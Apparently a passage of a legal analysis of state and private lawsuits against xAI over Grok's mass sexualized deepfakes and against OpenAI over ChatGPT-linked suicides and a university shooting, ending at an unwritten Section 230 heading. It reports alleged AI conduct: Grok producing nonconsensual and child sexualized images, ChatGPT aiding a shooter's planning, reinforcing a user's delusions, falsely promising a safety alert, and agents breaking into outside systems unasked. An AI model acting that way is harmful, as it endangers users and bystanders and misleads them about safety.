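xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, on August 4, 2025. A user who wanted to animate a generated image could choose among four settings, including "Spicy", which could produce nudity. Ten days later the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups asked the FTC, state attorneys general and federal prosecutors to investigate. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) cites a journalist who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first attempt without asking for nudity. The groups argued that xAI was probably violating consumer protection law as well as the laws that 38 states had passed against AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented.

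When the groups tested the product on August 11, it did not offer the Spicy setting for uploaded photographs. They warned that xAI could drop this limit at any moment and "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

The torrent came through a different feature. According to Virginia's later lawsuit, in December 2025 xAI gave all users image generation and editing on X, the social network it owned. A user could press an "edit image" button on a stranger's photo, or tag Grok in a reply and ask it to put the woman in a bikini. Grok routinely posted the result publicly.

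On December 31 Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and commented "Perfect". Baltimore's complaint against xAI, filed in March 2026, describes the post as marketing. It cites reporting that Grok made about 300,000 images in the nine days before the post and nearly 600,000 a day afterward, roughly eighteen times the earlier rate. Musk probably encouraged some users, but the trend had begun before he posted and the editing feature was new, so the jump is poor evidence of how much the post contributed.

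### Counting the images

There are two good estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted on X. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in eleven days, and found that 12,995, or 65%, were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

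Neither study established how many of the people shown had consented, though consent makes no difference for sexual images of children. Some images may depict invented adults, or people who asked for the picture themselves, as Musk did. Even if that were true of half the sexualized images in the nonprofit's sample, the other half would make up about a third of everything Grok posted.

Although misuse was a large part of what the image feature did on X, it was a small part of what people did with Grok overall. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon's complaint cites company filings showing that about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features as of March 2026. Even if a different person had requested each of the 3 million images, those people would make up less than 3% of Grok's monthly users.

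### What xAI changed, and who took action

Around January 8, 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Other users got a message saying they could subscribe to unlock the features. Payment details make users easier to identify, which may deter some abuse, but xAI was now charging for a feature it knew people were misusing. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still allowed such edits.

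California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that week. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced a demand that the company immediately stop creating and distributing such images. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote to xAI. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems and that "bad actors" were partly to blame, but thought Grok deserved special attention because it had made such images available at "the click of a button".

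The main public lawsuits came later. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI became public in February 2026, and by November xAI was called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

| Who acted | Legal basis | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| California | State civil law and the criminal ban on child sexual abuse material | Investigation opened; cease and desist letter sent January 16, 2026 |
| Baltimore | City ban on unfair, abusive or deceptive trade practices | Suit filed March 24, 2026 |
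| Virginia | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Suit filed November 23, 2026, seeking $2,500 per willful violation |
| Oregon | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Suit filed November 23, 2026, seeking penalties and a jury trial |

The entry for California comes from Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI*. The federal government had taken no action against xAI by the time Baltimore sued, according to Engadget's *Baltimore sues xAI over Grok deepfakes*. Baltimore sued under a local law, which may weaken its case. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told the news site Technical.ly that cities often do better when they allege violations of state consumer protection law.

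Private plaintiffs have also sued. One proposed class action reached a federal court in California on January 23, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November on plaintiffs who say Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs.

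### The states' case and xAI's reply

Virginia and Oregon both allege that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Virginia's suit cites xAI's instructions to Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Oregon says Grok lacked safeguards that the state considers standard in the industry: adequate testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks users exchange to get around restrictions.

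xAI says that the people responsible deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It says that it tightened its protections promptly, that automated classifiers now screen every request and check every image, and that it reports offenders to the police. In July it even sued a user over such images, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn at the technology blog Techdirt. Those users may well be liable, but under *Neovi*, the Qchex case, a violation can have more than one perpetrator.

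Much of xAI's defense depends on how hard it was to get around Grok's safeguards. If users needed elaborate tricks, xAI can argue that it took reasonable precautions and that determined criminals evaded them. That argument is hard to reconcile with a trend in which people openly asked Grok to put women in bikinis and it complied. It is stronger against complaints about what happened after January 14, when users had to phrase their requests more carefully.

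In its deception claims, Virginia says the January 14 announcement was false because people could still make sexualized images through the separate app and website. But the announcement, as Silverman describes it, was about the Grok account on X. Read literally, it could be true even if the app had no filter. The state would have to show that ordinary readers took it to cover Grok in general, or that the measures failed on X too.

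Baltimore's complaint has weaker evidence in two places. It says xAI promised that Spicy mode does not accept photographs of real people, but its footnote cites a website outside xAI's domain. It also treats a January post from Grok's account about "isolated cases" as an admission by the company. The post ends with a character count, which suggests that the chatbot wrote it, and xAI could reasonably deny that its chatbot speaks for the company.

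A deception claim would do little for a woman who has never used X and whose coworker uses Grok to undress her in a photo. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says the suit seeks justice for Virginians with X accounts whom the company misled. An unfairness claim could cover her if the court counts people who don't use X as consumers. Baltimore makes such a claim, but its complaint discusses injury, avoidability and public policy without comparing the harm with the feature's benefits. xAI will probably object to that omission, because Maryland law directs courts to give weight to federal interpretations of Section 5.

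Unfairness also fits these facts better than the theory about supplying the means to deceive. When someone publicly asks Grok for a fake sexual image of a woman and Grok posts it in reply, readers of the thread know the image is fake, but the woman is still humiliated.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

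The FTC enforces the removal duty. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to the news site Newsroom America. The act treats a failure to comply like a breach of an FTC rule, so a platform can face civil penalties for a first violation.

The act requires X, as a host, to remove images, but it places no such duty on xAI as the maker of the generator. Removal begins only after an image is public and the victim has found it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says she asked publicly and privately for the removal of sexual images Grok had made of her, some from childhood photographs, and that xAI failed to take them down (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes the suit). The removal duty might have helped her had it been in force that January, but it would not have stopped Grok from making more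 images. At the estimated rate of 190 sexualized images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in the 48 hours the act gives X to remove one.

Some images never reach a platform that has to remove them. For example, a user could make one in the Grok app and email it to the victim's employer. Many of the January images would also fall outside the act because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini shows neither.

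A removal duty, however, is much easier to apply. The victim tells the company that she did not consent, which it couldn't have known, and nobody has to weigh costs and benefits. The maker of a generator has to decide before anyone complains. xAI might argue that Congress considered this problem and chose to regulate publishers and hosts rather than generators. But the act doesn't exempt generators from other laws, so xAI could still be liable for generating the images even if X removed every reported one on time.

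### Comparing the cases on five facts

The table compares the San Francisco sites with Grok's image editing on X in January 2026 and with a hypothetical general-purpose image generator whose maker has installed filters that usually work.

| | Nudify sites | Grok's image editing on X | Filtered general generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised purpose | Undressing women | General use, with "Spicy" content as a selling point | General use |
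| Share of harmful use | Presumably almost all | Uncertain, but probably large | Small |
| Dedicated feature | The whole site | A button for editing other people's photographs | None |
| Notice of abuse | Obvious from the advertising | Public outcry and the company's own reports | General awareness |
| Cheap filter | Would leave little to sell | Apparently available | Already installed |

Grok's advertised purpose differs considerably from that of the nudify sites. "Spicy" suggests nudity, but adults may lawfully make nude images of people who don't exist. Virginia also cites xAI's early promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" other AI systems reject, but that promise was about questions, not photographs. Neither slogan advertises undressing real people. Musk's bikini post comes closer to doing so, although he had consented to that picture.

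The evidence that xAI had notice is much stronger. The Consumer Federation's first letter went to enforcers, so it put xAI on notice only if someone at the company read it. xAI's own reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children are better evidence. Oregon says the company has submitted more than 135,000 since the start of 2025, of which fewer than 13,500 were initially usable because the rest lacked information investigators needed. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January. The increase could reflect better detection as well as more abuse, but either way the company knew of the problem while the feature was available.

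A filter also looks cheaper here than one for fraudulent emails, because an image editor can detect when a user has supplied a photograph and asked for less clothing. xAI announced a restriction of this kind within about two weeks of the outcry. Changing an instruction for Grok to assume good intent would cost almost nothing, though it might not work well by itself.

A multipurpose system therefore resembles a single-purpose one when a distinct feature produces mostly harmful output and the company keeps offering that feature, unfiltered, after learning about the abuse. An incriminating slogan would strengthen the case but isn't essential. On its own, a high count of harmful images would prove less, since any service with 100 million users will produce some.

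### Treating a feature as a product

This argument works only if a court assesses the editing feature separately from the rest of Grok. The harm from 3 million images might seem small when weighed against everything Grok does, including writing essays and computer code. The FTC faced the same problem with International Harvester's tractors, and it weighed the missing warning rather than the whole tractor.

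Regulators could abuse this method. If they may draw the boundary anywhere, they can always define a "feature" that is almost entirely harmful, such as Grok's ability to undress strangers. By the same logic, a word processor's ability to write ransom notes would count as a harmful feature. A fair limit would be to count something as a feature only if the company launched, named or priced it separately, or could switch it off separately. The editing feature on X meets that condition, since xAI added it in December, put it behind a paywall in January and restricted it six days later. Spicy mode meets it too, but in August it worked only on images Grok had generated, so it's a less likely source of the January wave.

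Rytr's review tool would also qualify as a feature to examine on its own. That would not have been enough to sustain the FTC's complaint, because the FTC had found no published reviews from the tool. Grok, by contrast, posted its images in public, where researchers could count them.

### Lawful adult and satirical images

The best argument against liability is that a filter can't detect consent or humor. An adult performer may want to edit her own photographs, a shop to show its swimwear on a model, and a cartoonist to depict a senator in a bikini. A company that fears penalties will probably block all three. Masnick, who has no sympathy for the apps or for Grok, makes a similar objection to Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which he considers "ridiculously overbroad". xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026.

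The estimates for January show how much this objection depends on consent. Suppose a filter had blocked 90% of the 3 million sexualized images and, by mistake, 5% of the other 1.6 million. It would have stopped 2.7 million sexualized images and 80,000 harmless ones. But if half of the sexualized images were lawful, the filter would have blocked about 1.43 million lawful images to stop 1.35 million harmful ones. The filter might still be worthwhile, because losing a joke harms a user much less than a fake nude harms the person in it, but the choice would no longer be obvious. Detecting sexualized images more accurately would barely change the result.

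A narrower rule would avoid most of this loss. Virginia notes in its suit that most major developers stop their products from making sexualized images at all, but an order requiring xAI to do the same would ban much more than is needed to prevent the harm, as the 2024 order against Rytr did. xAI could instead stop Grok from undressing people in uploaded photographs but still let it make sexualized images of invented adults. It could also let the performer edit her own pictures after a live selfie confirms that she is the person shown, much as the CyberSpy order let buyers monitor a computer if they had its administrator password.

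The cartoonist satirizing a senator is a harder case, because a selfie check won't help and the senator won't consent. Allowing bikinis but not nudity for well-known politicians would permit most of the satire, and a court could reasonably find that xAI had to do no more than that. Grok would still have to work out which people in users' photographs are politicians.

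## State lawsuits over violence and self-harm linked to ChatGPT

At least nine states have sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes over violence and self-harm linked to ChatGPT. Unlike Grok, which made the harmful images itself, ChatGPT supplied only words, and people carried out the acts. Some of the people who died had been using ChatGPT, and consumer law can protect such users much as it protects buyers of any dangerous product. Others were strangers whom a user killed, and to protect them, the states need courts to extend consumer law further than they have in decided cases.

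### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. Four of the complaint's ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception, and the collection of children's data without their parents' consent. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud, and public nuisance. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable on every count except fraud.

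Florida's claims about ChatGPT's part in these deaths are still allegations, and the state took much of the detail from news reports and lawsuits by victims' families. The central event is the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that the gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had talked to ChatGPT about Hitler, assassination attempts and the Oklahoma City bombing, and had asked how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. ChatGPT allegedly replied that an attack with fewer victims could still get national coverage if it happened at an elementary school or a major college. The state says it also told him when the student union was busy and, minutes before the shooting, how to operate his pistol.

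Prosecutors reviewed the chat logs and opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI before the state filed its civil suit. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". That is doubtful, because a gun shop clerk who answered the same questions would not be guilty of murder unless he understood what the customer was planning. The state has an easier standard to meet in its civil suit.

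Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection act, and a violation counts as willful if the company *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If the court found 75,000 violations, the smallest number implied by New Mexico's verdict against Meta, the maximum penalty would be $750 million. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If the court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

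### Harm to the user and harm by the user

Florida describes about a dozen other cases, which raise quite different legal problems:

| What allegedly happened | Example | Who was harmed | Main difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave a user bad advice | A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine a supplement with an anti-anxiety drug | The user | Showing that the advice led to the death |
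| ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal user | Adam Raine, 16, killed himself after long conversations in which ChatGPT helped him plan his death | The user | Showing that the conversations contributed to the suicide |
| ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions | A man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT assured him that he was not crazy to suspect her of poisoning him | The user and a bystander | Separating the chatbot's influence from the effects of illness |
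| A user sought help with an attack | The Florida State University shooting | Bystanders | Showing that the answers mattered and that OpenAI should have recognized the danger |
| A user sought help in explaining away a death | A man suspected of stabbing his girlfriend asked whether a fall could account for her wounds | A bystander | The advice came too late to cause the death |

Many of these events took place in other states or in Canada. They are evidence of what ChatGPT can do, but Florida can't collect penalties for harm with no connection to the state.

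Consumer law is fairly well suited to cases in which ChatGPT harmed its own users. OpenAI advertised to parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". According to Florida, the free version did not check anyone's age, and OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, after Raine's death. These controls worked only if the family linked the child's account to a parent's. A parent who relied on the advertisement has a conventional complaint that the product was less safe than the seller claimed. However, Florida gives no date for the advertisement, which can't have misled a family whose child died before it appeared.

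One of the suicides may involve a more specific false promise. ChatGPT allegedly told Joshua Enneking that it would alert the authorities if he described imminent and specific plans to kill himself, then alerted no one when he did. If OpenAI had no system for making such reports, ChatGPT misinformed him about a safety feature when he might have needed it. OpenAI could object that a chatbot's reply is not a company statement. But customers are entitled to expect a product to describe its own functions correctly, so that objection seems weaker here than in the Grok case, where xAI could disown a public post about the company's conduct.

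Florida's evidence about medical advice supports its deception claim better than its claim of injury. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT on social media as a way to manage healthcare. Florida cites a 2026 study in which people who used AI chatbots got the diagnosis wrong about as often as people who diagnosed themselves. In the worst example, two users described similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. These results cast doubt on a claim that the chatbot is a reliable medical guide. But if people did no worse with the chatbot than without it, the study doesn't show that it injured them on average.

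When a user kills someone because of a delusion, the victim is a bystander, but the user hasn't misused the product in the way a fraudster does. The man who killed his mother had asked ChatGPT about his fears, and it allegedly agreed with him and treated her annoyance over a printer as a sign that she was protecting a "surveillance asset". The state can identify sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, as a specific defect. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made its responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". Reducing sycophancy would also do very little harm to honest users. These are therefore probably the easiest cases for a state to win among those in which a bystander died, provided it can prove that the chatbot made the delusion worse.

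### Florida's two tests for unfairness

Most of Florida's statutory claims offer little help to the people shot at Florida State University. Nothing in the complaint suggests that OpenAI's advertising misled them, and the claim about children's data does not concern them. Unconscionability, as Florida defines it, depends on one-sided contract terms, but the victims had no contract with OpenAI. That leaves the count alleging unfair practices, for which Florida quotes two tests.

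The older test comes from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision. Under it, a practice is unfair if it goes against established public policy and either substantially harms consumers or is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. A jury that thought it immoral to release a chatbot that gives advice on mass murder could apply this test without considering the chatbot's benefits.

Florida also claims to meet the three-part federal test, which a state appeals court applied in *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond* (2014). That case involved crimes by third parties. Thieves had stolen headlights from Porsche owners, who argued that the company should have warned them. The court would not let the owners sue as a class, partly because owners who already knew about the thefts might have been able to avoid the loss.

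Higher authority supports the older test. But Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to federal interpretations of Section 5. This favors the three-part test, which OpenAI will certainly ask the court to apply.

### The university shooting, element by element

Two deaths are clearly a substantial injury, and nobody at the student union could reasonably have avoided being shot. It is doubtful, though, whether the victims were "consumers". Florida refers at one point to harm that neither consumers nor "innocent bystanders" could avoid, but when it formally sets out the three-part test, it mentions only "Florida consumers of ChatGPT". Its best precedent is the *CyberSpy* order, in which a federal judge in Florida held that strangers can count as consumers in limited circumstances. But CyberSpy's software collected those strangers' data, whereas ChatGPT had no contact with the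 people Ikner shot.

Qchex created the bad checks and often mailed them, but ChatGPT did not supply the gun. A ruling for Florida on causation would therefore have to rely on the broader part of the *Neovi* opinion, under which a company can be liable for facilitating a predictable harm. OpenAI can also argue that Ikner would have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT, since the gun's manual explains how to fire it. The *Neovi* court rejected a different argument, that someone else would have harmed the victims anyway.

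Some of the evidence helps OpenAI. Florida quotes an answer about crowds that mentions Friday evenings, but the shooting took place on a Thursday. The answer about the pistol is better evidence for the state, because it came minutes before the attack. If Ikner didn't know how to operate the gun, a refusal might have delayed him. The answer about publicity may matter even more if it is clear from the logs that he was still deciding whom to attack.

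OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. This proves that the company knew about a type of misuse, but not that it knew about Ikner. In a separate federal suit by a victim's widow, OpenAI says it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida does not allege that any employee or automated filter had flagged Ikner's account.

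The state could reply that OpenAI's servers held everything needed to recognize the danger. ChatGPT also has a memory feature, on by default, that uses earlier conversations to personalize its answers. If OpenAI can connect a user's conversations to make ChatGPT more helpful, it will have some trouble arguing that it can't connect them to notice when the topics move from notorious killers to casualty numbers, a crowded building and a loaded gun. Florida doesn't make this argument, although it criticizes the memory feature for drawing users into longer conversations.

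Florida's most damaging evidence about OpenAI's priorities concerns GPT-4o. The company allegedly cut months of safety testing to one week to launch the model a day before a rival Google product, and Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. However, Florida's list of people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect" does not include Ikner. He may well have used it, since it was ChatGPT's default model at the time, but the state would still have to prove that he did and that longer testing would have exposed the problem.

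The facts about a later mass shooting, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are worse for OpenAI on this element. The company has acknowledged that it banned the killer's account months before the attack and considered telling the police, but decided not to. It therefore had specific information about one dangerous person. Florida doesn't allege that OpenAI had such information about Ikner.

Florida lists age checks, parental consent, warnings and better testing as the missing safeguards. Most of these would not have stopped Ikner, who was 20, and a public warning would not have helped his victims. The state comes closest to the problem when it objects that tips on "mass murder" are readily available, but it doesn't identify a measure that would have made them less available.

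Such measures exist, and their drawbacks vary a great deal. Suppose that 10 million users discuss guns or mass shootings in a given period and that ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest would flag about 1,009 people, of whom fewer than 1% are dangerous. Reporting all of them to the police would be a serious injustice to 1,000 innocent users, but staff could read the flagged conversations and report only the most alarming. If ChatGPT instead refused to tell the flagged users how to operate a pistol, the innocent ones would each have to spend a few minutes with a manual. OpenAI would have trouble showing that the refusal alone does more harm than good, even if it rarely prevents a killing.

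Florida alleges that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh "any benefits of ChatGPT use". This repeats the mistake of weighing the burns caused by International Harvester's tractors against the usefulness of tractors, and OpenAI should be happy to argue on those terms. A court could hardly conclude from a dozen terrible examples that ChatGPT's harm to the state outweighs its benefits to millions of Floridians. Florida would do better to challenge a narrower practice, such as giving instructions on handling a weapon to a user who has just been asking about mass shootings.

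Florida's case would improve further if it concentrated on what OpenAI did after April 2025. The state cites a reporter for the magazine Mother Jones who simulated planning a mass shooting and published the results in May 2026. ChatGPT allegedly told the reporter that a certain rifle "could be a great choice for your needs". By then OpenAI had good reason to know that such conversations could end in deaths, much as Wyndham knew the risk to its network after hackers first broke in. Because unfair practices include those likely to cause injury, Florida could seek an order requiring OpenAI to fix the problem without proving that ChatGPT caused the earlier killings.

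OpenAI's best defense is that no single question revealed Ikner's intentions. Historians ask about the Oklahoma City bombing, novelists ask what makes a crime notorious, and gun owners ask how a pistol works. One reporter's test also doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. OpenAI could argue that if courts judge each conversation knowing what followed, every provider will refuse to discuss violence. This defense is good against liability for any single answer, but weaker against a duty to consider the whole sequence of questions.

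### The request to stop new models

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida was relying on the federal children's privacy law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida said it was suing only under state law and cited the federal law merely to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. The judge agreed that the case belonged in state court, according to legal publisher Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any law.

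Florida had a practical reason to avoid a federal claim. It had earlier sued Meta directly under the federal children's privacy law, and a California judge refused to send that claim back to Florida for trial because Meta was located elsewhere (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). Uthmeier kept the case against OpenAI in Highlands County by relying only on state law.

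On September 28, 2026, soon after the case returned there, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state wants OpenAI to stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It also wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy, and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person.

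The restriction on new models has little to do with the deaths in the June complaint, which involved models OpenAI had already released. To support the restriction, Florida relies partly on newer incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without any user asking them to. The motion calls OpenAI's product "reckless" and "unacceptably risky" and demands "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Unless the order named the third party and the standard for approval, an appeals court could throw it out as too vague, as one did with the data security order in *LabMD*.

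The other requests fit the evidence better. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would directly address cases like Raine's, although it would also take a useful tool away from teenagers who use it for homework. A more limited order could require age checks and parental controls that work without a linked account, though none of these measures would have affected Ikner.

Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had already endorsed an injunction by calling for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can want rules for its whole industry without agreeing to a court order that binds it alone. OpenAI responded that it supports practical AI policies and additional safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by early December 2026.

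### Eight more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight allege that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities.

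Most of these allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's users. The main exception is Iowa's claim that ChatGPT coached people to hurt others, and its chances depend on the wording of the state's law. Iowa's statute defines an unfair practice in nearly the same terms as Section 5 and allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation. Montana's courts use a test much like Florida's older one. The statutes in Kansas and Arkansas prohibit deceptive and unconscionable practices but have no general ban on unfair ones, which makes them less helpful for bystanders. If a customer shot someone, a Kansas prosecutor would have to explain how OpenAI's dealings with the customer were unconscionable toward the victim.

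OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers get a version with added protections against content about violence and self-harm. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

An average reveals little about the users the states are worried about. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, that would add only three minutes to the average. The figures are better evidence of benefit, because they suggest that a ban on minors would mostly affect teenagers who use the chatbot without trouble. Requiring a parent's permission protects nobody if OpenAI doesn't check that the parent gave it.

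Kentucky had tried a similar approach in January 2026, when it sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Like most of the claims against OpenAI, that suit alleges that a chatbot harmed children who were using it. A victory for Kentucky would help other states with cases like Raine's, but it would not establish that a bystander is a consumer.

### Why the states expect to succeed

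States have recently used the same statutes successfully against Meta. In August 2026, five months after the New Mexico jury's verdict led to $375 million in penalties, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. According to Levy, the settlement resolved claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement was 48 times the New Mexico penalties, so a company facing dozens of state juries has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it would win most of the trials.

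Parts of the comparison with Meta are sound. Florida's claim that Altman overruled safety staff resembles New Mexico's evidence that Meta's public assurances conflicted with its own research. Both companies also allegedly designed their products to keep young people using them longer. New Mexico persuaded a jury although criminals who used the platforms caused some of the harm.

But the children those criminals targeted were users of Meta's platforms, and the state could say that Meta had misled their families about safety. The people at the student union had no such relationship with OpenAI. The harms also differ in scale. A feature that encourages compulsive use affects millions of people in much the same way, so a state can measure its effects with surveys and experiments. Conversations that end in a killing are extremely rare, and a jury has to decide in each case what the chatbot contributed.

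The $18 billion is also a settlement, not a court ruling. Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar protections for children, but they had no duty to do so. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a related point about the October suits, saying the company wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". If OpenAI settles as Meta did, it may well agree to age checks and less flattering chatbots. Those terms would protect its users, but courts would still not have decided whether consumer protection law covers the people its users attack.

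## Section 230, free speech and federal preemption as defences

Even if a court accepted that the people shot at Florida State University were consumers and that OpenAI had treated them unfairly, OpenAI could still win. It could argue that the claim is blocked by Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. It could also argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT wrote, or that federal law overrides Florida's. How well each defense works depends on what the state objects to.

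### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which ran an online message board, could be liable for its users' defamatory posts because it had deleted some posts for being distasteful. The ruling made it safer for a service to delete nothing. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

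Section 230 immunity has three conditions. The company must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from another "information content provider". The statute defines that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company that is partly responsible for creating or developing content therefore has no immunity for it, even if a user is responsible too. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so state attorneys general must also overcome it.

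### Accusearch and the stolen phone records

The FTC won the most useful precedent in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and several nearby states. *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (Hartz, 2009) concerned a website, Abika.com, that from 2003 to 2006 advertised access to anyone's phone records. A customer paid Accusearch, the site's operator, which passed the order to an outside researcher and then emailed the customer a list of the calls. The customer and the researcher never dealt with each other. Federal law barred phone companies from disclosing these records without the subscriber's consent, so obtaining them almost always required someone to break that law or get around it by fraud or theft.

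The FTC argued that the sales were unfair because they had exposed people to stalkers and made them pay to change phone companies. It said that nobody could avoid the harm, since researchers could get past passwords, and that there were no benefits to weigh against it. Accusearch didn't contest any of this on appeal. It argued that the disclosure ban applied only to phone companies and that only the Federal Communications Commission could enforce it.

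Hartz rejected both arguments. A practice can be unfair even if no other law prohibits it, and the FTC can act even if the practice involves breaking a law that a different agency enforces. A state deepfake law that punishes only the person who publishes an image therefore does not by itself give the maker of the image generator a defense under Section 5.

Accusearch also claimed immunity under Section 230, because the records came from phone companies and researchers. Hartz answered that "developing" information can mean exposing it to view. That definition alone would cover almost every website that hosts users' posts, so he used the word "responsible" to narrow the rule. A service is responsible for content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about it. Someone who builds a highway, for example, is not responsible for a bank robber who escapes on it. Accusearch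 was responsible because it solicited the orders and paid for the records, knowing that its researchers obtained them by fraud or other illegal means.

Hartz also relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Roommates.com* decision (2008), under which a website loses immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had required people looking for housing to state illegal preferences, such as whether they would live with gay men. In an earlier case, a dating site kept its immunity after someone used its multiple-choice menus to create a fake profile of an actress, because the menus did nothing to encourage defamation.

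Judge Tymkovich (2009) agreed with the result but thought the majority had unnecessarily stretched the meanings of "responsible" and "development". In his view, the FTC had sued Accusearch over its conduct, not the content of the records, so Section 230 did not apply. That reasoning would help the FTC against an AI provider that keeps a known fraud ring as a customer. But the majority declined to adopt it, because Accusearch would not have violated Section 5 without publishing the records.

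### Whether a chatbot's answer comes from someone else

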